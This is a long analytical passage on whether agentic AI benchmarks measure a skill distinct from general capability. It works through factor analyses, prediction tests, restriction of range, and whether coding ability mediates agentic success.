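If training on agentic tasks mostly improves other agentic work, agentic benchmarks should share a factor that tests of knowledge and reasoning lack. Detecting that factor requires scores from several benchmarks of each kind, but the table that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed had only two agentic benchmarks. Zhu's table has more, so Zhu's study is the most direct test so far. Zhu looked for a separate agentic factor and also used the same scores to try to predict each benchmark from the others, but the two results point to opposite conclusions.

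### The benchmarks and models

The scores come from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Only 96 of its 548 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) had scores on all twelve benchmarks, mainly because Artificial Analysis had run three of the agentic tests on fewer than 125 configurations each.

Zhu calls four of the benchmarks "economic" because they resemble paid work. They are GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, tau²-Bench and tau³-Banking. The last two are successors to tau-bench. In tau³-Banking, the agent carries out banking procedures, and the relevant policies are spread across many documents.

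The other eight cover science, general knowledge, scientific programming, physics research, long documents, instruction following and, in Terminal-Bench Hard, difficult command-line work. Zhu originally planned to group Terminal-Bench Hard with the economic benchmarks but later classed it as scientific coding. It is clearly agentic, so the table has five agentic benchmarks, if GDPval counts as one, and seven others.

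Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and their pass thresholds about an hour before downloading the scores. This is valuable in factor analysis because a researcher can often get a more appealing result by changing the number of factors or the rotation. The only evidence for the timing is the computer's own file records, but Zhu also lists the departures from the plan and reports that two hypotheses failed.

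### Looking for a separate factor

PC-1 accounts for 79.4% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis requires for 96 configurations. By the rule Zhu chose in advance, there is therefore only one factor, and the economic benchmarks have none of their own.

This is weaker evidence against an agentic factor than it seems. The earlier two-group example had an agentic dimension by construction, and its second eigenvalue was 0.94. Zhu's 0.91 is about what we would expect from such a table, although many other patterns could also produce it. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of factors, selected four.

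### Adjusting for release date

To remove the general upward trend in scores, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. This followed Kearns, who had made a similar adjustment for model size.

Parallel analysis still kept one factor at this step, so the general factor is not only a time trend. Krakauer likewise found that correlations among benchmarks stay positive after the effect of date is removed.

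It is much harder to say how far the adjustment weakened the factor. Release date accounted for about half the variance in models' scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu measured the factor's strength as its share of the common variance when the analysis extracts three factors, because with one factor the share would always be 100%. The adjustment lowered this share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This fall of 14.9 points just missed the plan's 15-point threshold. Its 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so the data are compatible with no change.

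The share is also unstable. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which cut the sample from 96 rows to 89, the share before adjustment rose from 74.5% to 90.2% and the fall after adjustment grew to 24.1 points. Removing seven rows is unlikely to change the models' measured abilities that much, so the shift probably occurred because the data barely determine which direction the method extracts as the first factor, a weakness Zhu acknowledges. Even in the full sample, rotating the same three factors to maximize the variance captured by the first would put its share above 80%.

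The adjustment can also remove part of any separate agentic factor. If companies began to train heavily for agentic work during the period, agentic skill would have risen with release date, and fitting a line to the dates would remove that rise along with the other improvements.

### What happens with three factors

The economic benchmarks do separate from most of the others when the analysis extracts three factors, which parallel analysis doesn't support. These are the loadings after the adjustment for release date:

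| Benchmark | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Tau³-Banking | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Tau²-Bench | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience (general knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
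| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| CritPt (physics research) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

All five agentic benchmarks load mainly on factor 1, including Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had put in another group. SciCode loads mostly on factor 2, so factor 1 isn't simply programming.

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. It involves no agentic work, yet it loads more heavily on factor 1 than either of the tau benchmarks, so "agentic" is at best an approximate name for this factor. Perhaps models that avoid guessing when unsure are also more careful agents, or perhaps both traits depend on something else, such as model size.

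The loadings are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.10 to 0.78 for tau²-Bench and 0.44 to 0.99 for GDPval. Factor 3 is almost entirely CritPt, and it correlates at 0.67 with factor 1 and 0.72 with factor 2, so the three factors overlap a great deal. When Zhu instead grouped the benchmarks by how strongly they correlated, ten of the twelve fell into one cluster, which left out IFBench and the agentic benchmark tau²-Bench.

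### Predicting each benchmark from the others

The second test measures whether several factors predict an economic benchmark better than one overall score does. For each of the four, Zhu proceeded as follows:

1. Remove the benchmark from the table and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Using four of the groups, extract three factors from the other eleven benchmarks and fit an equation that predicts the missing benchmark from them.
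3. Predict the scores of the fifth group, and repeat until every configuration has a prediction.
4. Do the same with the plain mean of the eleven benchmarks in place of the three factors.

The mean explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 81%. Release date and model size explained 46%. The gain from using three factors was similar across the four benchmarks:

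| Benchmark | Reduction in mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| Tau³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| Tau²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

A reduction of 0.037 on standardised scores is 3.7% of the variance. The reduction was almost the same with one configuration per model, and it grew to 0.059 with five factors. Zhu concludes that a single index omits some of the information in the table.

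That information doesn't seem to be specifically agentic. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, and the average gain across the eight was 0.048, slightly more than for the economic benchmarks. A separate agentic factor should produce larger gains for agentic benchmarks than for others. In the two-group example, the plain mean of the other eleven benchmarks would explain 68% of the variance in an agentic benchmark, and the best weighting of them would explain 81%. For a question-answering benchmark, the share would rise only from 80% to 83%. Zhu's gains are far more even, which is evidence against an agentic factor as distinct as the one in the example, but not against a weaker one.

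Part of the gain could appear even if there were only one ability. A plain mean gives a noisy benchmark as much weight as a reliable one, so an equation that can give noisy benchmarks less weight would predict better. A fairer comparison would use the score from a one-factor model, which weights each benchmark by how well it measures the factor.

Zhu tried the first of the three factors by itself, but it explained only 11% of the variance. The plain mean explains 77%, so a true general factor could not explain so little. The low figure is probably due to the formula for the factor scores, which in effect removes from each factor whatever it shares with the other two.

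The result reversed with a different kind of prediction method, possibly for the same reason. The gains above come from ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the factors, and a similar linear method gave nearly the same result. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the models into groups according to whether a score is above a cutoff. With these methods the three factors did worse than the mean on all four benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. If a model's general level appears only when the three factors are added together, a linear method can recover it easily, but a method based on cutoffs needs many splits and more than 96 examples. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the mean alone, so their results deserve less weight. Even so, the factors' advantage is small,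 at four percentage points, and depends on the prediction method.

### Why the two tests can disagree

The search for a factor has a much stricter standard for success than the prediction test. With 96 models, parallel analysis would keep a second factor in the two-group example only if the correlation between agentic and other benchmarks fell from 0.70 to below 0.58. The prediction test needs only a small improvement that is consistent across models, because it compares two predictions for the same models and most of the chance variation cancels out.

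Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the small sample, which makes the threshold for a second factor high. Adding models would lower the threshold towards 1 but never below it, so a second eigenvalue of 0.91 would fail however large the sample. Adding agentic benchmarks would help more. With eight benchmarks of each kind and the same correlations as in the example, the second eigenvalue would be 1.35, and parallel analysis would detect the second factor given enough models.

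### Withholding every agentic benchmark

Zhu removed only one benchmark at a time, which is the prediction test's main weakness as a way to tell whether general capability is enough to explain agentic performance. The equation for Terminal-Bench 2.1 could use scores from the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard, as well as from GDPval and both tau benchmarks. The figures of 77% and 81% therefore don't measure how well non-agentic tests predict agentic ones. Zhu describes withholding all the economic benchmarks at once as the sharper test, but did not run it.

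Such a test would first estimate each model's general capability from the seven non-agentic benchmarks, then use that estimate to predict all five agentic scores, allowing for curved relationships. The researcher would check whether models that beat their prediction on one agentic benchmark also tend to beat it on the others. Adding the other agentic scores as predictors would show how much they improve each prediction. The two versions of Terminal-Bench should count as one benchmark, since anything specific to command-line work would otherwise look like a general agentic skill. Repeating the procedure with other groups of related benchmarks, such as the science tests, would show whether agentic benchmarks have more in common with one another than those groups do.

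Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *PACE* by predicting agentic scores from non-agentic tests alone. They used 14 models and four agentic benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a version of it with images, SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) and GAIA (questions that require browsing and tools). Their predictors came from nearly 60,000 questions in 19 other benchmarks, some of which involve planning or calling a tool. For each model, they chose the 100 questions that best tracked agentic performance in the other 13, then used those questions to predict the model's score.

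The average error was 3.8 points, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. A low error can be misleading on its own. For SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the ordinary correlation was 0.61, which corresponds to about 37% of the variance. The errors could be small partly because the models' scores were close together.

Song and colleagues' method also chose surprising questions. Of the 100 it chose for SWE-bench Verified, which involves no images, 65 were visual and only 7 involved writing code. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already answer the coding questions, so these did little to separate the models. Choosing visual questions would make sense if they mainly measured general capability. But with so many questions to choose from and so few models, some of the choices probably reflect chance.

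Non-agentic questions can thus provide a good deal of information about agentic performance. But Song and colleagues did not compare their selected questions with a general capability score, so it is unclear whether the general factor alone would have predicted agentic performance as well. They also did not test whether adding results from other agentic benchmarks would have improved the predictions.

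Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that withholding whole categories of benchmarks made no significant difference overall to their predictions. But the predictions got worse (p < 0.001) when they removed every benchmark that correlated at 0.85 or more with the one they were predicting, whatever its category. This suggests that having a closely correlated benchmark improves predictions, even if it is of a different type. Running the category test on the agentic benchmarks alone would come close to the missing test.

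### Other ways to test for an agentic factor

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a component analysis of agents' scores on 54 benchmarks, covering 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The first component accounted for 67% of the variance and the second, which the researchers attribute to the scaffold, for 10%. Agentic scores evidently share a strong dimension, but an analysis without non-agentic tests can't show whether that dimension is the general factor or a separate agentic one.

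Unlike the four-axis model, a confirmatory bifactor model could separate agentic skill from general capability by design. In the bifactor model in *AI Cartography* (2026), every question depends on a general factor and on a factor specific to its benchmark. The specific factors are uncorrelated with the general one, so each captures only what the general factor does not explain. The data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has no agentic benchmarks. With a table like Zhu's, a researcher could specify one extra factor for all the agentic benchmarks, then test whether it improved the fit and measure how much of their variance it explained. Zhu recommends a confirmatory analysis of new data to check the three-factor result.

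Even an agentic factor that fits the data well could reflect the benchmarks' shared format, a shared skill, or both. A model that works well in a particular scaffold might do better at both customer service and command-line work for that reason alone. Psychologists address this problem by measuring each trait with several methods, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their approach to 56 AI benchmarks. It compares correlations between benchmarks of the same concept with correlations between benchmarks that share only a method. Applying this approach to agentic skill would mean running the same tasks in different scaffolds and presenting some of the same decisions to models as ordinary questions.

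## Whether the factor separates frontier models of similar scale and date

Someone choosing an agent usually compares a few leading models released within months of one another. Most of the correlations so far come from much more varied sets of models, so they could be high even if a general index helped little with that choice.

### Restriction of range

A correlation weakens when the cases compared differ little on the predictor, an effect called restriction of range. For example, floor area predicts a flat's rent well across a whole city but poorly among flats of 60 to 65 square metres. An extra square metre still adds as much to the rent, but these flats differ so little in area that location and condition account for most of the differences in rent.

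For agents, suppose that general capability correlates at r with agentic scores, and express both in standard deviations. Capability then accounts for r² of the variance in agentic scores, and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Now keep only models of similar capability, so that the standard deviation of capability shrinks to a fraction u of its original value. The part of the variance due to capability falls to r²u², while the rest stays the same. The correlation among the remaining models is

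restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation across all models is 0.90, the formula gives these results:

| Spread of capability compared with all models (u) | Correlation | Pairs of models that the index puts in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 62% |

The percentages assume normally distributed scores, and guessing would get 50%. In every row, a given difference in general capability goes with the same expected difference in agentic performance. But if agentic scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models and u is 0.2, differences in general capability produce a standard deviation of only 2.7 points among the remaining models, while everything else produces 6.5, so the index is a poor guide to choosing between them.

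The formula also assumes that we select models by general capability alone. But people may consider a model a leading one partly because it is a good agent, which lowers the correlation further. If general and agentic scores correlate at 0.90 across all models, they correlate at about 0.65 among the top tenth by general capability, but only 0.53 among the top tenth by the sum of the two scores. This is because a model that is weaker on one score gets into the second group only if it is stronger on the other.

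### How much of the agreement comes from size and date

The 0.90 in this example matches the median rank correlation Epoch AI found between the ECI and individual benchmarks. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the ECI is calculated from the same benchmarks. The wide range of models also raises the correlation, as it does for METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. In another article, Epoch AI gives FrontierMath as another measure that correlates highly with others partly for this reason, even though current models differ on it.

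Kearns measured how much of the agreement between tests comes from differences in model size, using 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The tests were 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64.

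Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task's scores from the logarithm of the parameter count. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted these curves, the mean correlation between the residuals was 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%.

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. But if it were nothing else, the correlations should have nearly disappeared. The fall to 0.48 is about what we would expect from a general factor that is only partly related to size. In a one-factor model, a mean correlation of 0.64 means a typical loading of 0.8. The dominant factor in Kearns's plain factor analysis shared 47.4% of its variance with size, so removing size would leave 52.6%. The expected correlation would then be

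(0.64 × 0.526) / (0.64 × 0.526 + 0.36) = 0.48

This calculation is much simpler than Kearns's analysis, which had five factors with differing loadings, but it shows that the fall is compatible with a substantial general factor among models of the same size.

#### The structured capabilities model

Kearns also built a model that takes account of size from the start. The structured capabilities model has two steps:

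1. Each capability depends on size, but models of the same size can differ: capability = weight × log(parameters) + deviation.
2. Each score depends on the capabilities, with room for the quirks of a particular test: transformed score = sum of (loading × capability) + error.

The transformation is a logit that allows for guessing, so the relation between capability and raw scores is S-shaped.

In the plain factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the common variance. The structured model instead had three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns describes the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as tasks that need reasoning steps or a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of things over several steps. The third appears mostly in the largest models and is the closest of the three to what an agent needs, although none of the tasks is agentic.

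The transformation seems to have produced this split, since the three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns applied it without including size. The split therefore does not show that the general factor disappears once size is included. All three factors in the structured model still rise with size, which accounts for 38% to 55% of their variance.

The structured model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. Kearns withheld each task in turn and used capabilities estimated from the other tasks to predict the highest scores on the withheld task. The mean squared error was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error, 3.56, so scores on the other tasks contain a lot of information that size doesn't.

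Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. Two models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of data, and the newer one may have had better training. Some of the remaining 0.48 could come from such differences. Leading developers mostly don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead and also found that one dominant factor remained.

### Comparing recent models

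Models from the same period can differ greatly in capability, because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) lists scores on both GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam for seven models, most of them from 2026. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.96, by a simple calculation that is not in the paper. But the list includes both Gemma 4 26B, with 82% on GPQA Diamond and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Claude Opus 4.8, with 94% and 50%. Comparing only models of similar date therefore does not narrow the range of capability very much.

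Closeness in rank has a larger effect on how well benchmarks agree. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using results up to January 2024. The benchmarks agreed less on models next to one another in the rankings than on the same number of models chosen at random, and the difference was greater for smaller sets of models. The six models with almost identical MMLU scores in Qin and colleagues' comparison were an extreme case of the same problem.

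#### Agentic and conventional tests

*AgentVQA* (2026) compares how recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 27B, rank on a test of the visual understanding that agents need and on conventional tests. The AgentVQA ranking correlated at 0.59 with the ranking on GPQA Diamond, 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (academic questions with images) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). The paper concludes that good general visual reasoning does not reliably predict agentic competence.

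Restriction of range could explain much of this. If general capability varied half as much among these models as across the whole field, a correlation of 0.59 would correspond to about 0.83 overall. If it varied 0.3 times as much, the overall correlation would be about 0.93. Nobody has measured the actual ratio for these models, and personnel psychologists dispute how far to trust such corrections. The conventional tests were also small. The researchers used only 150 GPQA Diamond questions, so a few lucky answers could change the order of models with similar scores.

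Model rankings on AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions agreed much better with those on SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark. Across twelve models, the rank correlation with SpatialWorld's physical track was 0.895. Recent models' rankings can evidently agree closely when two tests measure similar things. But both tests involve spatial skills, so their agreement isn't good evidence for a broad agentic ability that would also help with customer service.

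*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in companies, gives a non-agentic example of the same contrast. Twelve models' rankings on the benchmark correlated at 0.92 with their rankings on real changes. The general text leaderboard of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) put only 60% of pairs in the right order among the eleven models it listed. A specific test may therefore be much better than a general ranking for choosing among similar models. However, the models ranked fourth to eighth on real changes scored so similarly that small differences could reorder them.

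A specific test can be much less accurate. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) created tests for individual occupations and compared their scores with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, and in most cases the new tests did at least as well as existing general benchmarks. Zhu notes that this comparison used only ten models. Small samples make all these figures uncertain. Perlitz and colleagues found that the correlation between two chatbot rankings could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they compared.

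#### Leading models from late 2026

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, make the comparison closest to the choice that someone buying an agent faces. They used scores from 18 November 2026 for models with results on all nine benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's general index. Nineteen of these models had come out since 1 October. For each benchmark, Lin and Lin ranked the recent models by their results on the other eight, took the top half, and compared models that were within three places of each other.

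Eight benchmarks predicted which model would do better on the ninth about 71% of the time, compared with 69% for four benchmarks. Doubling the number therefore helped little, which suggests that adding more general tests would not remove most of the errors. Not all of the errors were near-ties, since the median gap on the benchmark being predicted was 6.5 percentage points.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the nine benchmarks include two agentic tests from the Terminal-Bench family and conventional tests such as AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Lin and Lin averaged the results across all nine, so the 71% doesn't show whether agentic scores are harder to predict than others. That figure means a general index is better than guessing at predicting which of two neighbouring models will do better at a particular kind of work, but it will still often be wrong.

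Frontier models sometimes differ so little that there is hardly anything to predict. On its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis rates three models released in September or October 2026 almost equally: Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of 25 to 27 points. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means judges would prefer the leading model's work about 51% of the time. No index could order these models reliably, and their order would matter little in practice.

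### Whether correlations weaken at high ability

Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the proposal that scores on mental tests correlate less strongly among people of high ability than among people of low ability. One possible reason is that low general ability holds a person back at everything, while able people differ mainly in their particular skills. Similarly, once models can all reason well enough to complete an agentic task, the amount of agentic training each has had might matter more than its general capability.

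The law differs from restriction of range. If it held for models, the correlation would be weaker among the leading models even if they varied as much in general capability as weaker models did.

Perlitz and colleagues found a pattern that looks like the law. Benchmarks agreed less as the comparison narrowed from all the models to those at the top, and they almost never agreed on the top three. But this result doesn't isolate an effect of high ability, because the top five models also usually span a narrower range than the top fifteen. They add that a benchmark that can't reliably separate its own top three models can't be expected to agree with another benchmark about them.

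Saturated tests, on which the best models get nearly everything right, produce the same pattern because differences in capability are much harder to detect near the top. This may have happened among Krakauer's models from 2024. If a logistic curve relates capability to the expected score, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 62% would raise a score of 95% to only 97%. On a test with 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, the first gain is about 3.4 times the standard error that comes from having a limited number of questions, and the second is only 1.2 times.

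The top scores on GPQA Diamond are now close together. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3% and, at another reasoning setting, second with 96.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 95.3%, about two questions behind first place.

Lin and Lin tested whether such small gaps persist by splitting models' saved responses to three mathematics competitions into two halves. They compared pairs of models that each got at least 95% of their responses right in the first half and differed by one correct response. In the second half, the order reversed in 8 of the 32 comparisons. Both halves used the same models and questions, so a different skill or a different test can't explain the reversals.

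*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), also by Zhu, found a similar weakness in five benchmarks with results for individual questions. It calculated how much information the questions gave about models at each level of capability. In all five benchmarks, this information peaked below the level of the top tenth of models. For one benchmark whose models fell within a narrow band of ability, raw accuracy correlated at only 0.21 with estimated capability. GSM8K scores correlated negatively with scores on a newer mathematics test, but only eleven models had scores on both, too few to count as evidence by the paper's own standard.

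Saturation could also make agentic skill look more separate from general capability than it is. Akhtar and colleagues, cited in Zhu's paper on economic benchmarks, found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Many well-known conventional tests are older than the agentic benchmarks, so correlations between the two kinds of test may weaken among leading models simply because the conventional tests no longer separate those models.

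Very difficult tests have the opposite effect. In Zhu's data, scores on CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam cluster near the bottom of the scale, so these tests do little to separate the weaker models. A collection of such tests could show stronger correlations among the best models than among the rest, the reverse of what Spearman's law predicts. To find out whether the law applies to models, researchers would need to compare stronger and weaker groups with equally wide ranges of capability, using tests that neither group finds too easy or too hard.

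## Whether programming ability explains agentic success

If a general index often puts similar models in the wrong order as agents, a test of something closer to agentic work might do better. Programming is the obvious candidate. On this hypothesis, general capability makes a model better at programming, and programming ability makes it a better agent:

general capability → programming ability → agentic success

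If programming ability explains agentic success, models with the same programming ability should do about equally well as agents, even if their general scores differ. Training that improves only a model's programming should also make it a better agent, including at tasks unrelated to software.

Agentic success probably depends somewhat on programming ability. SWE-bench Verified and much of Terminal-Bench consist of programming tasks, so a model that programs badly will fail them. Agents also often act by writing code. The software agent in *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) has only a command line, which it uses to read, search, edit and test. In *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), the model operates a desktop in OSWorld by generating short Python programs that click and type. According to *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), people already use coding agents to prepare their taxes and organise their notes.

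### HumanEval as a predictor

The programming component that Ruan and colleagues found, PC-3, depended largely on HumanEval, their only programming test. Their base models included CodeLlama and StarCoder, two model families trained specifically on code. Such models are better at programming than other models of similar general ability, which helps produce a separate component.

When Ruan and colleagues predicted agents' scores, programming (HumanEval) had a large weight for both AgentBench and AgentBoard. General knowledge (MMLU) also mattered for AgentBench, and arithmetic (GSM8K) for AgentBoard. AgentBoard's tasks involve simulated physical environments, games, websites and tools, so software tasks alone can't explain HumanEval's weight there.

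However, the weights are less informative than they look. All seven follow from the formula's three component weights, so HumanEval's weight couldn't change without changing others. HumanEval was also the only direct test of programming, while several tests shared the weight for common sense.

Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and took this as a sign that writing code and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. The result seems to suggest that general capability hardly affects programming, in which case it couldn't make models better agents by improving their programming.

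But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks. If the correlation comes from about nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.64 to 0.69. MMLU-Pro also has no scores for early models, and the best later models score above 90% on HumanEval, which leaves little room for differences between them. HumanEval's correlation with PC-1 was about 0.95 across the 19 models with scores on the five core benchmarks, but only about 0.39 across the nine.

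Krakauer suggests that newer models leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters, so programming has become less central to general capability. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the data, because these benchmarks test models without tools. HumanEval also correlated at 0.76 or more with the original MMLU, even after Krakauer removed the effect of release date. The two versions of MMLU test similar knowledge, so the near-zero correlation probably has more to do with the nine models than with programming.

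### What mediation can show

Mediation means that one variable affects another through a third. Suppose that general and agentic scores correlate at 0.85, general and coding scores at 0.90, and coding and agentic scores at 0.92. If general capability affected agents only through programming, the first correlation should equal the product of the other two, 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83. It is very close to that. The partial correlation measures how far general and agentic scores still go together among models with the same coding score:

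(0.85 − 0.90 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.92²)) = 0.13

Among such models, general scores would account for less than 2% of the variance in agentic scores. But coding scores would still correlate at 0.68 with agentic scores among models with the same general score. This seems to strongly support the hypothesis.

Yet the same numbers could arise if programming had no effect on agentic success. Suppose that one underlying capability determines all three scores, apart from independent errors, and that coding tests happen to measure it most accurately. The general index correlates at 0.91 with this capability, the coding score at 0.99 and the agentic score at 0.93. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives the original correlations:

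- general and agentic: 0.91 × 0.93 = 0.85
- general and coding: 0.91 × 0.99 = 0.90
- coding and agentic: 0.99 × 0.93 = 0.92

Models with the same coding score would then have almost the same underlying capability. The general index would add little information because it is a noisier measure of that capability.

This could easily happen, because a general index that includes saturated tests may measure capability less accurately than a few difficult programming tests do. Models whose programming scores are out of line with their general scores, such as Claude models that are unusually strong at software engineering, would help separate the explanations. But a developer that collects a lot of programming data may also collect a lot of agentic data, so comparing even these models could be misleading, and changing the training data is a better test.

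### Predicting coding agents from base models

In *Before They Can Solve* (October 2026), Yu, Bukharin and colleagues tried to predict how well a base model would perform as a coding agent after further training. Running base models as agents reveals very little about this, because five of the six they tried on SWE-bench Verified solved nothing.

They instead used successful attempts by fully trained models. For each attempt, they reran the task's tests after every change to the code until they found the first change that made the tests pass. They then showed the base model everything that had happened before that point and measured three things:

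- how much probability it gave to the successful change
- how often it could pick out that change from alternatives that failed the tests
- how often it could finish the task itself in at least one of up to 32 tries.

They compared the results for ten base models with the agentic scores of the trained versions. The table gives rank correlations for these three probes, built from repository tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE, and for four ordinary programming tests:

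| Test of the base model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the successful change | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Picking out the successful change | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Finishing the task, 32 tries | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| RepoBench (completing code that depends on other files) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
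| HumanEval | −0.39 | −0.57 |

HumanEval was an important predictor of agentic performance in 2024 but had negative correlations with it in 2026. With only ten models, neither negative correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't show that models that are better at programming are worse agents. Yu and colleagues think part of the problem is the narrow range of scores on such tests. But RepoBench scores covered less than ten points and still predicted SWE-bench Verified fairly well. The kind of programming seems to matter too. RepoBench requires a model to use code from elsewhere in a project, which a coding agent does constantly, while HumanEval's problems are short and self-contained.

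#### Repository work and the command line

The first two probes predict Terminal-Bench scores less well than they predict SWE-bench Verified scores, but the rank correlation between the two benchmarks across these ten models, calculated from the published scores, is itself only 0.83. The first two probes therefore predict the models' ranking on Terminal-Bench about as well as their actual SWE-bench Verified scores would, and the third probe predicts it better.

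Kimi K2 accounts for much of the disagreement. Its trained version ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified, with 71%, but eighth on Terminal-Bench, with 35%. Nemotron Ultra has almost the same score on SWE-bench Verified but reaches 54% on Terminal-Bench. Gemma 4 26B ranks higher on Terminal-Bench (sixth) than on SWE-bench Verified (ninth). The probes put both Kimi K2 and Gemma close to their SWE-bench positions.

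Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the benchmarks and suggest adding probes built from command-line tasks. They don't establish why Kimi K2 in particular does worse at the command line. Its later training may have focused on repositories, or it may be weaker at the system administration and security work that Terminal-Bench includes. In either case, "programming ability" would be too broad a term for the difference between these models.

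#### Questions without programming

Yu and colleagues also reran the questions that Qin and colleagues had made from records of agents' work. Base models' average scores on the software questions correlated at 0.88 with their trained versions' ranks on SWE-bench Verified, and the correlation was 0.90 for the web research questions. The web research questions don't test programming, so the similar correlations suggest that both sets measure something broader than programming ability.

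However, Yu and colleagues audited the software questions and judged 43% of them faulty, for instance because two options were identical and only one counted as correct. Without those faults, the software questions might have predicted coding performance better than the research questions did. As in the mediation example, an ability can look more important because its test is more accurate.

### Adding code to a model's training

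Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, changed the training data directly. They gave a Nemotron base model an extra stage of training on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), mostly from software projects: whole repositories, proposed changes and the discussions around them, and logs. In one version, they also included records of agents at work, which made up about a tenth of the data. They then gave all the models identical further training, most of it on agentic tasks:

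| Extra training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Software data | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| Software data and agents' records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Software data alone added about one point on each version of SWE-bench, while the Terminal-Bench score fell. Adding the agents' records then raised all three scores by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Each row comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, especially on Terminal-Bench.

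This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that more programming knowledge is enough to make a better agent. But the model had already learned from a lot of code before the experiment began. Programming ability could be essential up to some level and add little beyond it. The same amount of software data might have helped a model trained on hardly any code much more.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome from tests of the base models, including a version of the probability measure that Yu and colleagues used. These tests didn't track the final results closely enough to guide their choice of data. The two studies may be consistent, because the ten models that Yu and colleagues tested differed by more than 40 points on SWE-bench Verified, whereas the versions of one Nemotron model differed by only a few. That narrower range could explain why prediction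 was harder.

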